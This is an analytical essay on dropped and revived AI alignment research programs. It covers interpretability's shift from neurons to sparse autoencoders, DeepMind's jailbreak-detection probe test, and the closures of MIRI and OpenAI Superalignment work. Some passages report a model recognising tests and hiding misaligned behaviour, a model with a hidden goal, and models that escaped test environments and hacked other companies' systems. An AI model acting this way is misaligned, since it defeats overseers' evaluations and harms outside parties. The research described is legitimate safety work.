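| What ended it | A training method, then faster chips and more data | A new government funder | A company with a different view of the market |

Only backpropagation fits the usual picture of a revival, in which new evidence about an idea overturns the old objection, and even that evidence had existed for years before people paid attention to it. By 2012 the basic method was old, but the hardware and the supply of data had changed. China's reactor program began before it had any new results. GLP-1 already looked promising when Pfizer left, and Novo Nordisk rated its prospects more highly than Pfizer did.

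A funder who closes a program and waits for it to produce better results may wait a long time, because hardly anyone is left to produce them. It makes more sense to watch for outside changes that would remove the original objection to the program. For a dropped alignment agenda, these might include stronger models, cheaper computing, or the failure of the agenda that replaced it.

The people who kept working on neural networks probably shortened the gap before the field's revival. They didn't make computers faster, but when GPUs became useful, Hinton's laboratory already had people who knew how to train large networks, and the ImageNet result followed within a few years. If everyone had left in the 1970s, someone would first have had to rediscover the methods and train students.

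The other two programs fit this pattern. Molten-salt reactors had reports but no team with recent practical experience, and took nearly thirteen years to restart. GLP-1 had active laboratories, and another company took it up almost immediately. But a reactor takes much longer to build than a computer program, even with an experienced team. More researchers also stay with an obviously promising idea, and new funding arrives sooner, so a quick revival may be due to the strength of the idea rather than to the researchers who stayed. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

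Werbos's experience suggests that an idea's survival isn't enough if other researchers ignore it. CIFAR's program gave its members regular contact with each other and a way to recruit students for about $1 million a year, the same as the limit for a maintenance team in the earlier example. The program was cheap partly because universities already paid the senior members' salaries. Alignment researchers at small nonprofits rarely have university posts, so keeping an equally experienced group together would cost a funder considerably more.

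When that is too expensive, a funder can at least record why it is stopping. In 1991, Pfizer could have recorded that it was leaving because patients would not accept another injection, and asked someone to check every year whether this was still true. By April 2005, when exenatide won approval, that person would have had good reason to reopen the question. For an alignment agenda, the funder might write that current models are too weak for the experiments, and name the result that would show they have become capable enough.

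## What happened when interpretability researchers left single neurons and came back?

Alignment research has its own example of a dropped and revived program. Around 2023, most mechanistic interpretability researchers gave up on explaining language models one neuron at a time and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025 Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research, and in late 2026 researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic reported that single neurons are much easier to understand than the field had thought. Leaving single neurons and coming back took about three years, and many of the people involved stayed in interpretability throughout.

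### What a neuron is, and why people stopped studying them

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is called the residual stream, and every layer of the model adds something to it. Neurons do much of the adding. Each neuron computes a single number from the list, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector:

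$$x \leftarrow x + a(x)\,v$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $a(x)$ is the activation and $v$ is the neuron's own vector. In many recent models the activation is a product of two parts:

$$a(x) = s(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The model learns the weights $g$ and $u$ in training. The first part works as a gate because $s$ stays near zero unless $g \cdot x$ is positive. The second part sets the sign, so a neuron can add or subtract its vector, and it may have a different function in each case.

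Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe three observations that turned researchers away from neurons:

- Many neurons fire (have a large activation) on unrelated inputs.
- The way a model represents a concept seemed to change between layers, so a lesson about neurons in one layer might not apply in the next.
- Single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons, so no one neuron could explain how a model recalls a fact.

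The best-known example of a neuron responding to unrelated inputs came from an image model, InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two studies from 2023. In Anthropic's, which used a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The other, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

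### Superposition and how an SAE is meant to undo it

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains it with two neurons that hold five concepts.

Suppose the five patterns point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and a concept's score is how closely the current activity lines up with its corner. When a concept occurs alone, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so a rule that counts anything above 0.5 as present gives the right answer. But if two concepts that aren't neighbours occur together, each scores only 0.19, while the absent concept between them scores 0.62. The rule then misses both present concepts and wrongly reports the one between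 them.

Superposition therefore works only if concepts rarely coincide. If each of the five is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide about 0.1% of the time, compared with 26% if each is present 20% of the time. Most things people write about appear in only a small share of sentences, so superposition seemed plausible for language models.

Anthropic had also given a very small network 400 features to represent and only 30 neurons, which pushed it towards something like this strategy. This was good evidence that a network with too few neurons can use superposition, but much weaker evidence that large language models use it so heavily that nobody can interpret their neurons.

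*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. A comment on the post describes a neuron that tracks entropy, which rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy would conclude that the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

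If superposition is the cause, researchers have to separate the overlapping patterns before they can study anything else. An SAE is a second network trained to do this. It turns the model's activity $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to make the following as small as possible:

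$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes a poor copy, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. In the pentagon example, a successful SAE would turn two numbers into five, one for each concept. Researchers call the entries of $f$ features, and hope that each stands for one thing.

SAEs soon worked on more than toy models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. But Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activity at one layer with an SAE's copy usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this seemed true, though the conversion to computing power is hard to do well.

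### Google DeepMind's test

By March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of the previous year on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether SAEs helped with a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot even when users disguise them with jailbreaks.

The simple method for such a job is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The SAE version learned weights for a few SAE features instead. The team expected this to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

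The team used Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts used one of four jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text in an innocent task, such as counting its words. The hard test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that were not in the training prompts.

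The linear probe was almost perfect on the hard test, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 features did, and it also handled new prompts of the familiar kinds, but contrary to the team's prediction, it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

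The original SAEs had never been trained on the chatbot's own conversations, so the team fine-tuned them on some. This closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on the hard test.

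SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. An early version of the SAE probe relied on a feature for question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team fixed the data for both methods, since the flaw might also have hurt the linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this tilted the comparison slightly against SAEs, although they think they could have found the flaw another way.

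### The decision, and the case against the test

The team decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result would not have been enough to justify this. Other groups had also got disappointing results when using SAEs to probe models, make them forget things and steer their behavior, and the successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

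The team kept SAEs in its toolkit and said it might return to researching them if it had an important and tractable idea, or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems. Pfizer seems to have kept less when it dropped GLP-1, but the team didn't specify what result would make it return.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the task was a poor test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they use only a few sensible concepts, so a failure counts against interpretability in general on such tasks. Marks was also not surprised that interpretability adds little when people already have labelled examples of what they are looking for. It has a better chance when they can't get such examples,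 such as when distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes.

The team partly agreed, admitting in its post that in hindsight it was much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should win. Anthropic's own evidence was also mixed. In a 2024 study in its Transformer Circuits Thread, SAE features had advantages in a few situations for detecting questions about biological weapons, but probes on the raw activity were a strong competitor and much simpler.

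Marks is right that the test can't show whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but that was no longer the main question for a team planning its next year. The team already had a method that worked and took almost no resources, so it would have needed another important use for SAEs to justify continuing at the same scale. Marks's argument matters more for where the effort should go instead. If the trained classifier wins because it uses labelled examples, other interpretability methods would also lose to it on this task, and a funder should not expect to gain much by switching to one.

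### The pragmatic turn

The team described its new direction in December 2025. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make SAEs copy a model's activity more accurately. Nobody knew how accurate the copy had to be, so the team couldn't tell from a better score whether the tool was becoming more useful. In the essay behind the talk, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues call this a significant tactical error.

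Their remedy is a proxy task, a measurable job on today's models that stands in for a goal on future ones. In the main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behavior in 0% of tests, partly because it could tell they were tests. Researchers measured how its activity differed between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activity while rerunning the tests. Misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the single pair of prompts.

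The team still allows research that starts from curiosity, but with a time limit. After about two weeks, the researcher looks for a proxy task that could confirm the finding. If there isn't one, the researcher tries a different approach or another project. Ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks remain, in the team's words, "one bet among several".

Two weeks is a sensible limit for a project inside a team that can switch topics easily, but too short for deciding whether to continue a whole agenda, which may need a new tool before it can produce anything measurable. One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' essay argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which mostly supports the new approach, points out that the team doesn't explain how researchers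 would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal.

Shortly afterwards the same team released Gemma Scope 2, a large new set of SAEs and related tools. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attribute the release to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models behave. The team had stopped trying to perfect SAEs but still supplied them to people who found them useful.

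### The return to neurons

While most of the field worked on SAEs, some researchers kept studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing how a model produces an answer takes no more neurons than SAE features. They also built a system for tracing answers through neurons alone.

Cammarata's essay then brought the subject to a much wider audience. Cammarata works at Goodfire and had helped establish the older view of neurons. In the essay, Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate halves, since adding a vector and subtracting it can serve different functions. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

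Cammarata thinks many of the neurons that look like mixtures began by detecting one thing and came to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the combination odd.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. Goodfire also sells interpretability, so it benefits if the field looks promising.

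Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published Goodfire's more formal measurements in November. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small blocks of neurons and sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. (Bushnaq's warning about SAEs applies here too, since a small rise in loss can hide a larger drop in ability.)

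They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. A harder test was to write new text that would activate the neuron, and some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that are truly polysemantic.

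Shone and Dunlap's study at Anthropic, also from November, is useful because it comes from another organization and answers all three of the old observations. Its main idea is to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on text about two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" in both cases.

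In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's vector also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behavior in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

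The detection result is what you would expect from Marks's argument. SAEs did worse than trained classifiers in 2025, and neurons usually did too in 2026. But Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons without any labelled examples, whereas DeepMind's SAE probes had thousands, so the results don't show whether neurons or SAEs are better detectors. Neurons do have the advantage that using them doesn't require training a second network.

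### Larger models use more neurons

On November 28, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire's measurements of sparsity came from a single model. The reply covers 23 open models and asks how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them:

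| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8% also leaves out one block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

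This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete account of what a model does. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 800 hours to read the neurons behind one token in the largest Gemma 3 model. AI agents could read them faster, but someone would still have to make sense of the result. It is less of a problem for an auditor who wants to find the few neurons behind one suspicious behavior. It also doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a model can use very many neurons that each have a clear function.

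testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt, which is that the findings depend on the prompts that researchers study. People wanted interpretability partly to explain and anticipate behavior that nobody expected. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe in the rare situations where a model does something dangerous.

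### Was leaving neurons a mistake?

Given the evidence available in 2023, it was reasonable to move most of the effort away from single neurons, since nearly all the measurements favored doing so. Two separate groups had found neurons in language models almost unreadable, and superposition explained why. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way around the problem and produced striking features within a year.

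However, the evidence was weaker than its influence suggests. The standard example of superposition in a real network came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. The correction is more credible because it concerns Cammarata's own work. Somebody could probably have checked the claim at any time after publication.

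Some of the difficulty in interpreting neurons was real but temporary. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with design improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. The tools had also improved. In 2023 no AI agent could have examined thousands of neurons, run experiments on them and tested descriptions of them. Researchers who had stayed with neurons would therefore have made slower progress than the 2026 results suggest, and might reasonably have given up.

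The bigger mistake was to build so much on the assumption that researchers could split a model into its true features. The later transcoders and crosscoders are variations on the SAE, so funding all three did little to protect the field against their failing together. DeepMind's doubts in 2025 applied to the whole family. Linear probes and steering vectors, which don't depend on that assumption, were the methods that kept working.

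Still, readable neurons wouldn't eliminate superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their vectors must overlap. Researchers who study the residual stream directly may still need SAEs or something like them.

### What the detour cost and how cheap the return was

Nobody has published what the field spent on SAEs. If 50 to 100 people worked on them full-time for two or three years, they did 100 to 300 years of work, which would cost roughly $30 million to $90 million at $150 an hour. Computing was also expensive. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Storing that data for one month would cost about $2.2 million at a typical list price of 2 cents per gigabyte, though Google would pay less.

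Most of this work was useful. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, and researchers used them to find a hidden goal in a test model and signs of planning ahead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new type of SAE, so the work continued at Anthropic after DeepMind cut back.

The SAE's basic idea of compressing activity and then rebuilding it also led to other tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one model puts a language model's activity into words and another model tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Anthropic used this tool to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests.

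The loss from leaving single neurons should be measured against what the same researchers would otherwise have done. If they would have spent three more years on neurons, the loss is probably moderate, because the models and agents that made neurons readable arrived late. Shlegeris's complaint that interpretability drew talent away from better work would apply whether they had studied neurons or SAEs.

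Returning to single neurons took very little money or effort. Every model already contains its neurons, open models are free to download, and people who had studied neurons before 2022 were still in the field. The Anthropic study came from a fellowship project, and five people wrote Goodfire's technical paper. AI agents did much of the tedious work, and they make most experimental programs easier to restart. This supports the guess that an experimental agenda with public tools can restart in months, but it is close to the easiest possible case because nobody had to win back a company's trust or rebuild a scattered team.

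Switching cost too little to explain why researchers took three years to return to single neurons. They believed that studying neurons was hopeless, so few had a reason to look again. One researcher could have spent a month each year rechecking the main evidence on the newest open models, at about $24,000 per check at the same hourly rate. For a program that is cheap to restart, regular checks are a better use of money than a permanent maintenance team.

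Large teams are still moving in different directions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year from fully decomposing networks to research that should help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning and that incidents of bad behavior need investigating. These are good reasons even if Cammarata is right about neurons. But the shift leaves the ambitious version of the agenda more dependent on Goodfire, a company whose investors will want a return.

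A lab that is unsure whether to assign researchers to single neurons again can reasonably wait a little. The group behind inneratom-ai has promised a study that will label neurons and test the 90% figure. Starting neuron work takes few resources, so a lab that waits for the study loses only time.

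## What happened when MIRI and OpenAI ended alignment programs?

Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research after a test and kept the team together. OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, ended alignment programs with much less evidence about whether the ideas worked, and many of the researchers left. Several continued the work under new employers or funders, which makes it possible to see how much of a program researchers can take with them.

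### MIRI's two research programs

MIRI had changed course before. According to its update on mission and strategy (MIRI, 2024), its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 its main program was agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents.

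In 2017 MIRI added a second research program without dropping the first. It told donors that it had been interested since 2015 in exploring several programs at once when it could support a larger team (MIRI, 2017). The new work involved more engineering. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to find a practical way to build AI that people could align without relying on gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through many small corrections. MIRI kept most of this research private.

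Three years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject, or a flaw in the underlying theory.

The difference matters a lot to anyone else who might want to try the idea. Suppose an outsider gave the theory a 30% chance of being sound, and thought three years of work on a sound theory had only a 20% chance of visible success. The failure should then lower the 30% to about 26%. If a sound theory had an 80% chance of visible success, the failure should lower the 30% to 8%. Ambitious programs are usually closer to the first case, so they can fail without revealing much about their central idea.

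Soares's second reason for stopping was that the work was going too slowly. With AI advancing towards a deadline, Soares thought it was better to give up and look for a program that might finish in time than to continue a slow one. This fits the bandit example, where someone with three years left should abandon a doubtful agenda at a probability of success that would justify continuing with ten years left.

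MIRI wound the program down gradually. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others explored new ideas. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in total in 2020 and expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021, so the decision mostly moved effort and saved little money. It still gave both research programs some support through 2022. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said they personally thought a research push in 2020 and 2021, apparently this one, had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. Outsiders can't check that judgment because they haven't seen most of the work.

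### From research to policy

MIRI changed its priorities again in 2023, putting policy and communication ahead of research, and announced the change in January 2024. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which left those staff with less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence.

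Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance it. That belief counts as much against debate or interpretability as against agent foundations, so none of this was evidence against that agenda in particular. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed in a note added to the announcement. She argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that it should hire more people to do experiments.

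MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that parting ways made the most sense.

One reader of the announcement asked why an organization that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that could use the extra time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, although he was glad the work existed. The reader had a point. In the rule for maintenance teams, the amount worth spending depends on $q$, the yearly chance that someone will want the program back. If MIRI won the pause it was campaigning for, $q$ would rise sharply, because slow theoretical work would have time to finish. This makes agent foundations a good program for MIRI to maintain on a small scale.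 The best argument against this is that someone else could maintain the program, and that the theorists might do better elsewhere.

A commenter on the strategy update raised a different objection, that MIRI was concluding too much from too few attempts. By the commenter's count, perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought must carry light, and to them the problem would have looked hopeless too. The analogy doesn't show that alignment is solvable, but it suggests that failures of approaches with shared assumptions are correlated and shouldn't be counted as independent.

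### Where the theorists went

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), posted that August, former team member Abram Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. Discussions about the decision had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs took up more. After a little over a month without a job, Demski had no grant and had set up a page where supporters could pay for the research directly.

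The research hardly changed. Demski studies when a self-modifying agent will keep the properties that make it safe, a question closely related to when one intelligent system can trust another. MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes Demski's mentoring, gives a reason for approaching this through theory: intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, so observations of them are harder to generalize.

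By January 2026, according to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026), grants and donations had covered 2025 and 2026, and Demski was raising money for 2027. One paper had treated self-modification as a special action whose effects the agent knows for certain. The next paper dropped that assumption and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski had also taken on four newcomers, two of whom co-authored the first paper.

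Other theory that MIRI supported has continued elsewhere. In 2020 MIRI singled out infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities one is considering. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organization, reported new work on the framework, including some by MATS scholars, and was separating that work from its own activities. The nonprofit Resolution lists agent foundations among the areas it would like to cover. Its founders think some ideas from the field could be useful for existing language models, sooner than the people who developed those ideas intended.

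The theorists mostly lost time and each other's company. A commenter who was helping them find a new legal and financial home reported in 2024 that they hadn't settled on a leader or an agenda, and that the most likely outcome was an umbrella organization for individual researchers. The commenter had first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake, because the team should be ready for when AI could speed up its work, but after talking to the team decided that it would be healthier outside an organization that had lost hope in it. Another commenter pointed out that the theorists could now approach funders who disagree with MIRI's politics.

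Agent foundations research could move elsewhere because so much of it was public. A newcomer can read the papers and ask their authors questions. The secret program that MIRI began in 2017 left much less for others to continue, and the secrecy may also have made it less likely to succeed. Demski thinks that secret research goes significantly more slowly because it gets less feedback, and says it was never clear what MIRI would do if it discovered something good enough. Some people at MIRI disagreed with him about the speed. Either way, a funder of secret work will probably lose nearly all of it if the program closes, unless someone arranges in advance for a successor to see the records.

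### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* gave the goal as building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then running it on vast amounts of computing power to align much smarter systems. The team planned to work on scalable oversight and study how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks people can't. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods would catch them.

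OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team whether this meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had provided it evenly while its total computing power doubled every year, the share for alignment would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the last.

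Kahn's six sources, all anonymous, agreed that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders set its allocation every quarter and routinely turned down its requests for extra chips in between. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It could have argued that most of the four years remained, or that the promise also covered other teams' alignment work, since it had said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, but neither argument would have helped researchers who needed the chips that winter. Leike also complained in public that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, so the account doesn't depend on anonymous sources alone.

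In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, as people might one day have to do. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips prevented the more ambitious projects.

The team had also lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of chips. In November 2023, Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of the sources said that access to chips got worse after this, while another said it had been bad from the beginning. Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

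Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach that gave more weight to testing models in development than to theories about future ones. That strategy is defensible, but they didn't cite any result showing that the team's methods had failed.

### Its people, its methods and later reorganizations

Reassigning researchers does not ensure that they stay. Fortune (2024) reported that at least seven safety researchers had left OpenAI by August 2024, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told the magazine that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left. John Schulman, a co-founder who had been leading alignment work, went to Anthropic, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

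Anthropic, a rival company, has since come closer to the team's main goal. Kirchner was one of the researchers behind its 2026 experiment with AI agents that do alignment research, a limited version of the automated researcher that OpenAI had promised to build. OpenAI hasn't abandoned the subject either, since its mentors still offer fellows projects on scalable oversight. The closure moved much of the work to other teams, but it was a more serious loss for OpenAI than for the field as a whole, because a competitor now employs some of the people who knew the program best.

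OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff several times since, although not every change ended a research program:

- In early 2026 it broke up a seven-person mission alignment team, which Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes as having promoted the company's mission. Despite the name, that is a different job from alignment research.
- In July 2026 it put safety and research under one leader, Mia Glaese, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, as TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports.
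- In August the Financial Times reported that it had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the company's denial. OpenAI said that leaders for each type of risk now report to its head of safety.

A merger could bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, and it need not mean losing any expertise. Departures are a more worrying sign. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people from safety, ethics and mission roles who left within about two months, and cites a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization. The reorganization was under way just as those models were found to have escaped their test environments and hacked other companies'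 systems. Even a reorganization that is worthwhile in the long run takes up researchers' time, and this was a very bad month for OpenAI to lose it.

### Do these endings count against the ideas?

Only MIRI's 2017 program ended mainly because of how its research had gone, though Soares couldn't say what had gone wrong. MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations because its leaders thought too little time was left and preferred another strategy. OpenAI's Superalignment team ended after a fight over who should run the company, a shortage of chips and the departure of both team leaders.

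An organization's reason for closing a program may not apply to others considering taking it over. MIRI's argument about time applies to any funder who expects powerful AI as soon as MIRI does and thinks theory will take longer than that. It is less persuasive to a funder who, like Resolution, expects AI agents to speed up theory. Sutskever's quarrel with Altman was specific to OpenAI and would not affect another organization that took over the work.

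Closing a program for internal reasons also wastes the chance to learn from it. OpenAI had recruited a team and chosen its methods, but closed the team after ten months without finding out what those people could do with the computing power it had promised. The closure produced no research result comparable to DeepMind's test of SAEs, which may have been imperfect but gave critics such as Marks something specific to dispute and other groups a result to use in their own decisions.

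### Debate, from OpenAI to Resolution

Research on debate has continued even as its researchers changed employers several times. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method at OpenAI in 2018. Its appeal is that a judge may be able to settle a dispute without checking all of the work. Suppose an AI presents the result of a 1,000-step calculation and a second AI disputes it. The second AI asks for the figure after step 500. If it accepts that figure, the mistake must come later. Otherwise, the mistake must be in the first 500 steps. Repeating this ten times narrows the dispute to a single step, which a person can check.

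The method depends on the honest debater being able to tell which half contains the mistake. A dishonest AI might build an argument so tangled that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw.

Other people could work on debate without Irving or OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, spent much of 2020 on it and published two alternative versions, although MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most proposals from outside. After leaving OpenAI, Irving worked at DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, where debate was again part of the research. The institute's alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for that fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

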